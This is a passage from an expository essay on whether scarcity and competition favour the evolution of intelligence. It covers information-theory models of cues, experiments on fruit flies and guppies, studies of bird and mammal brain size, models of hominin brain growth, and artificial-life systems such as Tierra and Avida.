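$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The difference is again 0.53 bits, although this second calculation doesn't use the number of young a plant leaves. If successful offspring left 40 young instead of 4, the line would grow ten times as fast with or without the cue, so the cue would still multiply growth by 1.44.

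The plant needs an organ to read the cue. If the organ uses up a fraction $c$ of the offspring the plant could otherwise have had, growth falls to $2.89 \times (1 - c)$. This stays above 2, and the organ spreads, as long as $c$ is less than about 31%. Above that, even a perfectly accurate organ won't spread. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, note that earlier work had proved that the value of information is never negative. But if collecting the information takes away more offspring than using it adds, ignorant individuals leave more descendants.

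The value of the cue also depends on how much the environment varies. Suppose 95% of years are wet and the cue is as accurate as before in both wet and dry years. In 1,000 years there are 950 wet years, and the cue wrongly points to a dry year in 95 of them. It correctly points to a dry year in 45 of the 50 dry ones. About two in three years that follow a dry cue are therefore wet, and the plant should still make most of its offspring suited to a wet year. The cue now adds only 0.12 bits, so the organ is favored only if it reduces the number of offspring by less than about 8%. Even perfect foresight would add only 0.29 bits, because that is all the uncertainty there is to remove.

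This ceiling limits the fourth link in the chain, continuing pressure. With equal numbers of wet and dry years, improving the cue's accuracy from 90% to 99% would justify giving up another 24% of offspring. Going from 99% to 99.9% would justify only about 5% more, and once the cue is perfect, there is nothing left to gain. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) reports that in a different model, each further bit of information adds less to growth than the one before. For the pressure to continue, the environment has to become harder to predict, as it may during an arms race.

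When mistakes aren't fatal, a cue usually adds less to growth than the ceiling set by the information it provides. In one of Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues' examples, plants suited to the year leave 5 young in one kind of year and 3 in the other, while unsuited plants leave 1 in either. If the two kinds of year are equally common, a perfect cue removes one bit of uncertainty but adds only 0.65 bits of growth. The cue adds less because a plant that can survive either kind of year is already partly protected against being unsuited to it.

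The model makes the ceiling look lower than it often is because it assumes that every individual sees the same cue, so when the cue is wrong, they all go wrong together. If each seed instead has its own sensor, which is right 90% of the time independently of the others, then 90% of the seeds are suited to the year every year and the line grows by a steady factor of 3.6. The sensor is then worth 0.85 bits, enough to be worth having even if it reduces the line's growth factor by up to 44%. This is consistent with the theorem. *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics* (2015) explains that the information in the environmental cue sets the limit, not what a single individual's sensor picks up. So nobody can find the limit for an animal by testing how well one individual reads its surroundings.

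The theorem is about model populations. *The Physics of Life* (2025) suggests studying the value of information in real populations by adapting chemostats, vessels in which researchers can measure how fast microbes grow under controlled conditions.

### When learning beats a fixed habit

An animal that learns uses its own experience as a cue. Dornhaus compares two kinds of bee to show when learning is worthwhile. Both have to find flowers and extract nectar and pollen. The solitary cactus bees of the south-western United States are specialists that inherit a program for recognising and handling cactus flowers, so they waste no time on other plants and make few mistakes. Bumblebees are generalists. They can learn to get food from almost any flower, and even from tunnels and mazes built by scientists, but a young one may take quite a while to learn what a flower is.

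The cactus bee does better where the same flowers bloom generation after generation, and it would do worse there if it spent its first days experimenting. The bumblebee can live in more kinds of places and will probably cope better when they change, but neither bee is more advanced than the other.

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens worked out when learning should evolve. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. This is close to Wang's view of when intelligence beats instinct, but Stephens measures the pace of change against the animal's lifetime.

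Suppose 70% of bees hatch where blue flowers have the most nectar, and the rest hatch where yellow ones do. A bee with an inborn preference for blue will on average have 70 good days out of 100. A bee that learns spends its first 10 days testing flowers and gathers nothing, but then chooses the right colour 90% of the time, so it does better, with 81 good days. If 95% of bees hatched where blue was best, the inborn preference would do better, with 95 good days to 81. It would also do better, with 70 to 54, if the flowers changed so often that what a bee learned early on was right only 60% of the time.

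The value-of-information result leads to the same two conditions. Where the best action almost never changes, $H(E)$ is small and there is little to learn. Where experience is a poor guide, $H(E \mid C)$ is nearly as large as $H(E)$, so learning removes little uncertainty. Dunlap and Stephens observed in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009) that biologists had "few hard facts about how learning evolves". One of the few direct tests is an experiment on fruit flies. Dunlap-Lehtilä reports in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009) that the two conditions together determined whether learning evolved in the flies.

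Dridi and Lehmann (2016), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, argue that learning can be an advantage even when the best action doesn't change between generations, if an animal faces too many different challenges to inherit a response to each. In their model, an animal has a fixed number of memory slots. Each slot holds either an inborn response, which is always correct, or a learned one, which may be less good and which the animal forgets if it doesn't meet the challenge again soon enough.

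For example, imagine an animal with 10 slots in a world with 1,000 challenges. It meets them in groups of five, and each group lasts a long time before another replaces it. With 10 inborn responses, it is prepared for 1% of what it meets. If it instead uses all 10 slots for learning, and forgets any challenge it hasn't met in the last 10 steps, the chance that it remembers the one in front of it is about

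$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

In a world with only 10 challenges, inborn responses would cover them all, so learning would add nothing. Dridi and Lehmann find that the share of memory given to learning generally increases with the number of challenges, although it also depends on how the challenges are grouped and how quickly the groups change. Memory is the scarce resource in their model, and its scarcity favours learning.

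So Stephens's first condition is probably too strict. It should require only that inborn responses are inadequate, and change between generations is just one reason they might be. His second condition still holds, because Dridi and Lehmann's learners also need to meet the same challenge again before they forget it.

Complexity doesn't always favour richer behaviour, though. In *On the fitness of informative cues in complex environments*, Mafessoni, Lachmann and Gokhale (2020) studied organisms that face more environmental states than they have possible forms. They found that greater environmental complexity can reduce the number of forms an organism adopts, since a single compromise form may do well enough in several states. Gershenson's inference from complex ecosystems to complex organisms therefore also needs further conditions.

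### Why scarcity works in both directions

When food is short, a poor decision is more likely to leave an animal with no offspring, so intelligence becomes more valuable. But a hungry animal also has less energy to spare for a brain. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of shortage.

Suppose an animal needs 3 units of food a day to stay alive and puts anything left over into breeding. It can feed in two places. With a simple brain, it divides its time equally between them. With a better brain, it always finds the richer place but needs 1 more unit a day.

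| Food per day in the two places | Left for breeding, simple brain | Left for breeding, better brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 and 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

When food is plentiful everywhere, the better brain finds nothing useful and reduces the animal's breeding by a seventh. When one of the places fails, the same brain doubles what is left for breeding. Food is short in both of the last two rows, but the result depends on how evenly the shortage is spread. If it is the same everywhere, the better brain uses up the only unit of food that could have gone into offspring. If it is uneven, only the animal with the better brain can breed.

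In the example of wet and dry years, halving every plant's young would likewise not change the cue's value, because growth with and without the cue would fall by the same proportion. Shortage makes a cue more valuable when it hurts unsuited plants proportionally more than suited ones. For plants that leave 5 or 3 young when suited to the year and 1 when unsuited, a perfect cue is worth 0.65 bits. If conditions became so harsh that unsuited plants left no young, it would be worth a full bit.

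An animal can also deal with shortage by needing less. Some insects and crustaceans become dormant until conditions improve, which takes very little nervous tissue. Natural selection therefore favors a larger brain only if it helps the animal more than dormancy or other low-energy solutions would.

### What this view predicts

If competition generally pushes life towards intelligence, abilities should accumulate. If intelligence is an accident, it shouldn't follow conditions closely. If it evolves only where it is useful, abilities should match how each animal lives, even among close relatives. Sticklebacks, for example, are small fish that learn landmarks well when they live near lake bottoms, where landmarks are reliable. Dornhaus reports that sticklebacks living in open water, which offers no reliable cues, haven't evolved this skill.

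The view also predicts that animals will lose abilities they no longer benefit from. *Evolutionary Biology of Animal Cognition* (Dukas, 2004) describes a small crustacean, *Gammarus minus*, that lives in both surface springs and dark caves. The surface animals have eyes with about 40 facets, while the cave animals have tiny eyes with about five. The part of the brain that handles vision is twice as large in the surface animals, but the part that handles smell is 25% smaller. Vision is not intelligence, but this is what we should expect if animals keep nervous tissue only when its benefits justify the resources it uses. We would not expect the loss from a general drive towards better information processing by itself.

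Abilities should also be uneven within a single animal. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own by very subtle differences, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young. This is probably because rejecting eggs works so well that few warblers ever face a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for recognising one. Rats easily learn to connect a stomach illness with something they tasted earlier, but not with a light or a sound, according to *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*. In nature, food is a much more likely cause of stomach trouble than a light.

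This view's most distinctive prediction is that scarcity favours larger brains where food is unevenly spread and an animal can learn where to find it, but smaller brains where food is short everywhere or impossible to predict. If scarcity always promoted intelligence, it would favour larger brains in both cases.

This view can be made to fit any brain after the fact, because it is easy to say that a large one must have been worth its drawbacks and that a small one must not have been worth enlarging. To test the view, biologists have to estimate the benefits and drawbacks before they look at the brain. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) explain in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that this is hard because comparisons between species depend on assumptions about a past that often can't be known, and because models differ in how they define "change".

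This view supports general expectations about life on other planets but few specific ones. Dornhaus points out that two species in the same place can live in very different environments, because each depends on its own food, predators and nest sites. A desert is predictable for a bee that needs one kind of flower and unpredictable for a bee that needs whatever is in bloom. Astronomers could therefore measure a planet's climate exactly and still not know which of its species had to learn. If the planet supported enough different ways of life, some species probably would have to.

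Human-level intelligence is harder to explain on this view. The human brain already required a lot of resources, and each enlargement had to benefit the individuals who had it enough to outweigh the additional burden. A general advantage to the species, or the technology that came much later, can't explain these enlargements. Unless sexual selection was responsible, as Dornhaus suspects, an explanation would have to identify something early humans could gain by thinking that other large-brained animals could not, and show that this gain outweighed the food, time and slow childhoods that larger brains required.

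## What living things show about scarcity, competition and brains

If intelligence evolves only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, uneven food shortages should favour larger brains, and uniform shortages should favour smaller ones. This is hard to test in wild species because each has its own long history. Biologists can create the shortage themselves with fast-breeding animals, keep several populations apart for dozens of generations, and measure what each one gains and loses.

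### Breeding flies for learning and for poor food

Fruit flies can learn that a particular place to lay eggs tastes bitter. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) used this ability to breed better learners over 51 generations. The flies met two egg-laying surfaces, one flavoured with bitter quinine. Those that later laid more of their eggs on the other surface contributed more to the next generation. Their learning improved markedly within about 20 generations.

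Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that fruit fly larvae from populations selected for better learning were worse at competing for limited food. The larvae did worse even though the selection had acted on what adult females remembered.

Kolss and Kawecki (2008), in *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress*, tested whether the trade-off also works in reverse. They divided one population of flies into 24 lines and kept half on normal food. In the other twelve, every second generation grew up on food with a quarter of the usual sugar, yeast and cornmeal. Usually 20 to 40% of the eggs became adults within 14 days, and only those flies could breed. After 28 generations, flies from these twelve lines survived better on the poor food than flies from the other lines, developed faster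 and were smaller as adults.

Kolss and Kawecki then tested learning in flies raised on normal food, so that hunger couldn't affect the result. They shook the flies while exposing them to one of two smells, waited three hours, and let them choose between the smells in the dark. On a scale where zero means the training made no difference, the lines kept on normal food scored about 0.22 and the poor-food lines about 0.15, roughly 30% less. A weaker sense of smell can't explain the gap, because the poor-food lines avoided the two smells slightly more strongly than the normal-food lines did.

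This is good evidence that scarcity can reduce learning ability, and it fits the cost-benefit view, since the food was equally poor throughout the vial and a larva had nothing better to find. But the experiment also selected for fast development. A fly that took 15 days left no offspring however well it coped with the diet, so the loss of learning may come from hurried growth or a smaller body rather than from poor food itself. Kolss and Kawecki also tried to breed half of the lines in each group for better learning, to see whether flies could both learn well and cope with poor food. The attempt failed, perhaps because they selected each fly on a single choice, which is largely a matter of luck, so the experiment couldn't answer that question.

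Flies also seem to trade lifespan for learning. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. But Kolss, Kawecki and others had earlier found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasitic wasps. *What are the costs of learning?* reports only modest drawbacks in one such wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, which researchers had bred within ten generations to learn quickly. The drawbacks of learning evidently differ between species and between traits, so the fly results don't show how strongly learning trades off against other traits in general.

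Flies also compete for mates, and this competition has the opposite effect. Males normally fight off rivals on rotting fruit before courting a female. The New York Times (2014) describes an experiment in which the biologists Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced males into monogamy. After a few dozen generations without rivals, males had become worse at learning, so competition had apparently maintained the ability. This fits Dornhaus's suggestion that sexual selection can drive intelligence, although learning in flies is far simpler than human-level intelligence.

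Within the same species, competition for scarce resources appears to reduce learning when larvae are growing on bad food, but to maintain it when males are competing for mates.

### Selection that discards information

Selection can also favour simplicity when nothing is in short supply. Spiegelman's group started with three-gene RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* describes 74 successive transfers, each moving a little of the copied RNA to a fresh tube with the same ingredients. The RNA became shorter and was copied faster. By the end it had lost all three genes but kept the sequence that the copying enzyme recognises.

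According to *Protein engineering*, the shortened RNA spread 15 times as fast as its ancestor. *Viruses and Evolution* reports that it shrank from 4,217 units to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* reports 3,300 to 470. In both accounts, it lost more than 85% of its length.

The genes slowed copying and gave nothing in return, because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and the RNA didn't need to build a virus.

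*Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes a later experiment in which "host" RNA carries the gene for an essential part of its own copying enzyme. Tiny droplets contain the machinery to make that part. Shorter strands without the gene appear spontaneously and act as parasites, using the hosts' enzyme to be copied. If all the hosts lost the gene, none of the RNA could be copied. The system diversified into several kinds of host and parasite instead of ending with a single stripped-down RNA.

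The difference between the two systems shows that competition can either simplify competitors or make them more varied, which matters for the arms-race argument. Selection discarded information when the surroundings performed the function it had served. An animal in a safe place with steady food may be in a similar position.

### Guppies with larger brains

Biologists have tested the drawbacks of a larger brain directly by breeding guppies for brain size. They can weigh a guppy's brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed at least twice beforehand, as *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* explains. They started with three groups of 75 pairs. In each group, the offspring of parents with large brains for their body length founded one line, and the offspring of parents with small brains for their body length founded another. After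 two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the two kinds of line, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*.

*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer young. The brain and gut both take a lot of energy to maintain, so we should expect this kind of trade-off if both draw on one limited supply.

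A later experiment, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, exposed the fish to predators. Larger-brained females survived better, but brain size made no clear difference to males. So the same increase in brain size can benefit some members of a species more than others, even in the same environment.

Breeders enlarged guppy brains in two generations, so wild guppies must already carry the inherited variation that larger brains require. Something other than a lack of variation has kept their brains from evolving to be larger, and an obvious candidate is that guppies with larger brains have fewer young.

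### What brain size measures

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the guppy experiment showed larger brains improve learning. They had already criticised using whole-brain size to compare the cognition of species. Different brain regions do different work, including sight, smell and the control of movement. A species can therefore have a large brain because it sees well or moves skilfully, and two species with equally large brains may be good at different things. Kotrschal and colleagues published a reply defending their interpretation.

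The *Nasonia* wasps support part of the objection. The selected wasps learned faster, but their overall brain size and the relative sizes of their brain regions had not changed. Learning can evidently improve through changes that measuring brain volume would not detect.

Comparisons between species have a further complication, because large animals have large brains. Biologists therefore usually compare a brain with the one expected for an animal of that size:

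$$\text{relative brain size} = \frac{\text{brain mass}}{a \times (\text{body mass})^{b}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting a line to many species. In Fristoe and Botero (2019), *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, $b$ is about 0.59 for birds, so a bird twice as heavy as another should have a brain about 1.5 times as heavy. If a lineage doubled in weight and its brain stayed the same, its relative brain size would fall by a third.

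Measurements of brain and body size are also uncertain. In *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022) compared data on more than 1,000 bird species and found that these measurements differed substantially between datasets. An apparent link between brain size and ecology may therefore depend on which dataset a researcher uses.

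Brain size gives some indication of ability. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* calls the connection "highly controversial" but lists several results in its favour. For example, relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem among 39 species of carnivore, and absolute brain volume predicted how well primates could hold back an impulse. The two studies used different brain measures and different tests, which is a reason to treat brain size as a rough clue. It is most useful when many related species show the same pattern and researchers have some separate evidence about behaviour.

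### Islands can shrink brains or enlarge them

*Myotragus balearicus*, an extinct relative of goats from the Balearic Islands, was long the standard example of an animal whose brain shrank to save energy. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* gives the older estimate that the *Myotragus* brain was 50% smaller than those of similar animals of the same weight. The usual explanation was that the animal had fewer predators to avoid and more competition for limited food.

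More recent estimates are smaller. *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei* (Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 17% compared with mainland relatives from the Late Miocene, several million years ago. It adds that *Myotragus* may have inherited much of its small brain from a mainland ancestor. If so, living on the island can't have caused most of the difference.

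Orgebin and colleagues scanned the skull of *Hoplitomeryx*, a five-horned ruminant that lived on an island in what is now Italy. On a scale where 1 is the brain size expected for an animal's body size, *Hoplitomeryx* scored 0.68 and *Myotragus*, another island ruminant, scored 0.44. The argali, a living mainland sheep, scored 0.63, so the *Hoplitomeryx* brain was not unusually small. Its score comes from one skull and an estimate of the animal's weight, but it is enough to show that island ruminants didn't all lose brain tissue to the same extent.

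*Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* reports that this small island fox has a larger brain relative to its body than the supposed rule would predict. Its small body may be part of the reason, since a lineage whose body shrinks faster than its brain will have a relatively larger brain even if it gains no brain tissue.

Island birds show a more general increase in brain size. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (Sayol, Downing and colleagues, 2018) compared 110 species that live only on oceanic islands with 1,821 others, using measurements of more than 11,500 museum specimens. The island species had larger brains for their body size, even compared with their closest mainland relatives, so the result is less likely to reflect only which families live on islands.

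Island birds seem to have evolved larger brains after they arrived, rather than large-brained birds being better at colonising islands. Sayol and colleagues tested this by estimating ancestors' brain sizes from the family tree. The ancestors of colonising species didn't have noticeably larger brains than other ancestors, but the descendants on islands had larger brains than the mainland birds they came from. The evidence for that last difference is only moderately strong.

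Sayol and colleagues suggest that the food supply on islands changes more from year to year and that birds there can't easily leave when it fails. A bird that can change how it feeds has an advantage in such a shortage. Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos, for example, normally pick insects off leaves, but in drought years the insects retreat into crevices and the finches use tools to get them out.

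Their own statistical model gives this explanation a smaller part than one might expect. It contains three routes from island life to larger brains, and multiplying the coefficients along each route gives its contribution:

| Route from islands to larger brains | Calculation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| More variation between years | 0.449 × 0.034 ≈ 0.015 | about 9% |
| Longer development of young | 0.322 × 0.155 ≈ 0.050 | about 30% |
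| Direct effect, cause unidentified | 0.104 | about 61% |

The first share could be an underestimate, because satellite measurements of vegetation may be too crude a guide to what a bird can eat. The second route could also run the other way, since a larger brain takes longer to grow. The model gives some support to the idea that unpredictable years favour larger brains, but most of the island effect remains unexplained.

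### Two ways to survive a bad winter

Birds that stay in the far north all year face both scarcity and unpredictable weather. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) studied more than 1,200 bird species in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* and found that birds are more likely to have large brains for their body size where the environment varies more. But grouse live in some of these variable environments and have some of the smallest brains of any bird for their size.

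Grouse fit a wider pattern that Fristoe and Botero found among birds. They studied 1,280 bird species that don't migrate and divided the world into six regions by climate. In most regions, the species' relative brain sizes formed a single cluster around the average. In the coldest and most variable regions, more species had large brains and more had small brains than chance would produce, and almost none fell in between. Among 623 migratory species, those that breed in the same regions showed no such gap, which suggests that winter is responsible for it.

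The large-brained resident birds include crows, which can get through the winter by hiding food or switching to new ways of finding it. The small-brained residents deal with scarcity in other ways. They eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are easy to find even in snow but require a large gut. Their large bodies help them withstand cold and hunger, and they lay many eggs, so their numbers recover after a bad year.

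A medium-sized brain may give a bird the worst of both. The following figures are invented, but follow the pattern that Fristoe and Botero propose:

| Relative brain size | Adults that die each year, per 100 | Young that replace them | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Medium | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Large | 15 | 20 | +5 |

A medium-sized brain reduces the number of young but isn't good enough to help more adults survive. If something like this is true, small-brained birds in the far north can't evolve large brains gradually, even though large brains work well there, because natural selection would reverse each small increase.

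Large-brained birds must then have come to live in the far north some other way. Fristoe and Botero cite earlier work which found that these birds' lineages evolved large brains in fairly stable places and later moved to variable ones. The 2016 study by Sayol and colleagues instead favours the view that brains grew after birds moved into more seasonal regions. On that view harsh winters select for larger brains, whereas on the earlier one they only determine which existing birds can stay. Fristoe and Botero's evidence can't rule out that winters select for larger brains, but it fits the earlier view very well.

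Some mammals in cold places also have smaller brains. Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, report smaller brains at high elevation in two families of rodents and attribute them partly to the large amount of energy that brain tissue uses.

### Competition with companions

The social version of the arms race predicts larger brains in animals with more complicated relationships. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, tested this in 1,886 bird species. How the young develop and how adults find food both had clear effects on brain size. Social bonds and territorial behaviour also had effects, but in directions that didn't support the social hypothesis.

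Mammals give a little more support to the idea that social rivalry favours large brains. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that diet was consistently associated with brain size in primates, but also found some evidence for social pressure. In carnivores, home range size seemed most important. These comparisons have all the problems of brain size as a measure, and a species' average group size is a poor guide to how hard its members have to think about one another. Still, if social rivalry were the main reason for large brains across the animal kingdom, its link to brain size should have been much easier to find.

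### Brains after the dinosaurs

The extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago removed many of the mammals' competitors and predators. In 2022 the palaeontologist Ornella Bertrand and her colleagues reported that mammals' brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies, because their bodies grew faster than their brains as they occupied the empty habitats. Several lineages evolved relatively larger brains only later, perhaps because those habitats had filled up and competition had increased.

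If expected brain mass rises with the two-thirds power of body mass, a mammal lineage that becomes ten times heavier is expected to have a brain $10^{2/3} \approx 4.6$ times as heavy. If its brain only doubles, its relative brain size falls to 43% of what it was. The early fall in relative brain size therefore doesn't mean that mammals became less intelligent. It does suggest that, with few competitors around, a larger body was a better use of energy than a proportionally larger brain.

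*A Digital Endocranial Cast of the Early Paleocene (Puercan) 'Archaic' Mammal* describes a brain cast from *Onychodectes*, one of these early mammals, which lived soon after the extinction. The animal's neocortex, the part of the mammal brain involved in learning, memory and combining the senses, occupied only a small area on top of the brain. A later relative of *Onychodectes* had a far larger one, as do most modern mammals.

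The timing of the later increase supports the idea that competition favours larger brains, but other things changed over the same millions of years, including the climate and the plants that mammals ate. Nobody can measure competition among extinct animals directly, so competition remains a plausible explanation for which fossils provide only a weak test.

Larger brains seem to have helped mammals survive a much more recent wave of extinctions. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out as humans spread and the climate changed. The larger-brained species were more likely to survive, after adjustments for body mass and ancestry. Such extinctions can raise the average brain size of the remaining species even if no species evolves a larger brain. A survival benefit to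 species during sudden change can't explain why selection favoured larger brains in individuals beforehand.

### Models of the human brain

The brains of hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, tripled in size over about four million years. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled how an individual should divide energy among its brain, its body and reproduction when a better brain brings skills for getting more energy. They compared the challenges of getting food from nature alone, with partners and against rivals. The model best reproduced human brain and body sizes when individuals mostly faced nature alone and cooperation played a smaller part, while competition between individuals hardly mattered.

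That result counts against the idea that people became intelligent by outwitting one another. But the model was about ways of getting energy, so it didn't test rivalry over mates or the sexual selection that Dornhaus favours.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a follow-up model in which brains and bodies evolve from those of australopithecines, small-brained early hominins. It reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. Surprisingly, brains expand in this model as a by-product of selection on fertility, not through direct selection for larger brains. Selection favors more ovarian follicles that mature late in development, and the inherited changes that produce more of these follicles also produce a larger brain.

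Dog breeders see this effect when they breed only the tallest dogs and also get bigger paws, without selecting for paw size. In the 2024 model, the link between fertility and brain size appears only under certain conditions, including a challenging ecology and something like cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the skills of the last.

If the model is right, each enlargement of the human brain doesn't need a separate advantage to explain it, as long as the whole package of changes led to more offspring. But the model doesn't make human-level intelligence look inevitable, because one of its conditions is cumulative culture, which is part of what has to be explained. Few other animals have anything close to it.

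A model that matches the fossils shows that its causes could have produced them. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) argue that comparing models with fossils is the best available way to study a unique, unrepeatable event, provided that researchers make rival hypotheses equally precise and test them against the same data. Until someone does that for sexual selection and the social arms race, the 2024 model's success can't rule them out.

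### When scarcity favours brains

Scarcity seems to favour brains when the shortage is intermittent and the animal can ease it by changing its behaviour. Examples are a drought that drives insects into crevices and a northern winter for a bird that can hide food in autumn. Uniformly scarce food in a vial does not meet these conditions, and neither does a diet of conifer needles, which are poor food but always available.

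For scarcity to favor a better brain, the animal must also lack an easier solution. Migrants can leave before winter, and grouse can digest twigs and replace their losses by laying more eggs. A bird on a small island has fewer places to go, which may be why the same bad year selects more strongly for a better brain there. An animal that already devotes its energy to a large gut or many young is less likely to gain from a slightly better brain, even if a much better one would help.

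Competition favours learning when success depends on responding to what rivals do, as it may for male flies looking for mates, but not when it depends on growing or copying faster than they do, as it did for Spiegelman's RNA. Having fewer predators can make a brain less useful at the same time as crowding makes food scarcer, so the loss of brain tissue in *Myotragus* can't be attributed to hunger alone.

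Most of this evidence comes from comparing species that differ in many ways, and researchers often identified the kind of shortage an animal faced after they knew its brain size. A stronger test would give two sets of fly populations the same small amount of food, spread evenly for one set and concentrated for the other in places the flies could learn to find. The cost-benefit view predicts that learning ability would decline in the first set and improve in the second.

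Both sets would also need enough time to grow. A shortage that kills slow developers, as the 14-day limit did in the fly experiment, can select against learning even where there is plenty to learn.

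## What happens when evolution is run on computers

Fly experiments compare a few dozen populations over a few dozen generations. Artificial evolution applies copying, variation and selection to programs or simulated creatures. Experimenters can run it for many thousands of generations, restart it from the same point and change one condition at a time, so it tests the claim about scarcity and intelligence more directly than fossils or living animals can. But the experimenters also decide what is scarce and what helps a program leave copies, and the results depend heavily on those decisions.

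### Programs that compete for processor time

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra was a block of computer memory that could hold 60,000 instructions, filled by programs that copied themselves. Processor time stood in for energy, and memory for living space. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, so about 750 copies would fill the memory. The system then deleted old or faulty programs to make room for new ones. Copying errors introduced variation. Ray didn't give the programs a task or score them, so a program succeeded by leaving copies.

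A Tierran program couldn't write in its neighbours' memory, but it could run their code. It found the next piece of code to run by searching outwards for a matching pattern, and the nearest match might be in another program. A mutant that had lost its copying routine could therefore still reproduce by using a neighbour's. Such parasites soon appeared, some only 45 instructions long. Programs that resisted the parasites followed, then programs that exploited the parasites, and then cooperating groups and cheats that exploited them.

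This was a real arms race, and nobody had planned its stages. However, programs copied themselves one instruction at a time, so a program half as long could copy itself about twice as fast. When every program got the same amount of processor time, selection favoured short ones, and self-copiers as short as 22 instructions evolved. Scarcity and competition had mostly produced efficiency, as they did with Spiegelman's RNA. Tierra's programs also remained the equivalent of single cells. *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* (Thearling and Ray, 1994) called the step to multicellular forms one of the greatest challenges for such systems.

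### Rewarding the steps on the way

Richard Lenski, who ran the long experiment on *E. coli*, also worked on a later system called Avida. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, which removed the advantage of being short. Programs got more time if they read in numbers and computed any of nine logical functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-digit binary numbers and marks every position where they agree.

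Performing one of the easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. These factors multiplied one another, so a program that performed all nine functions ran $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times as fast as one that performed none. This reward is far larger than the benefit a guppy gets from a larger brain.

Lenski and his colleagues then varied which of the eight simpler functions earned a reward. EQU always did.

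| Simpler functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| Six or seven | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| None | 50 | 0 |

The difference between the first two rows could be chance, but the difference between the first and the last could not. A rough calculation shows why the simpler functions mattered so much. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and the ancestor already contained three of them. There are 26 kinds of instruction, so getting the other 16 right all at once would take about

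$$26^{16} \approx 4 \times 10^{22}$$

random tries. If selection instead kept each correct instruction as it appeared, 16 × 26, or 416, tries would be enough on average. The first figure is too pessimistic because many different programs can perform EQU, but the contrast between one large jump and many small steps is real.

No single simpler function was essential, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 lineages just before it evolved EQU. Some changes along the way were harmful. In one population that the researchers followed closely, the 110th change destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the program's rate of reproduction. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful change, EQU stopped working.

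Avida is also a good test of Gould's idea of replaying the tape of life. All 50 populations in the first row started from the same ancestor under the same conditions, yet 27 never evolved EQU in the time allowed. The successful lineages took between 51 and 721 steps. Contingency had a large effect on whether and when EQU evolved, but success was common when simpler functions were rewarded.

If this applies to brains, the fifth link, from clever animals to human-level ability, is more likely to hold if there are intermediate abilities that each give a net advantage. Avida can't show whether such abilities exist in nature, because Lenski and his colleagues supplied the intermediate steps themselves. EQU is also a fixed calculation that programs inherit rather than learn, so it is closer to instinct than to intelligence in Wang's sense.

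### Simulated creatures with brains

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, from the early 1990s, came closer to the conditions in the claim. Each creature had simple vision and a neural network, a set of connected units loosely modelled on neurons. It inherited the network's general layout, and the connections changed with experience. Food energy was scarce. The creatures could eat, mate, fight and eat those they killed, and in the basic set-up the computer didn't use a score to choose which of them reproduced. They evolved ways of finding food and dealing with one another.

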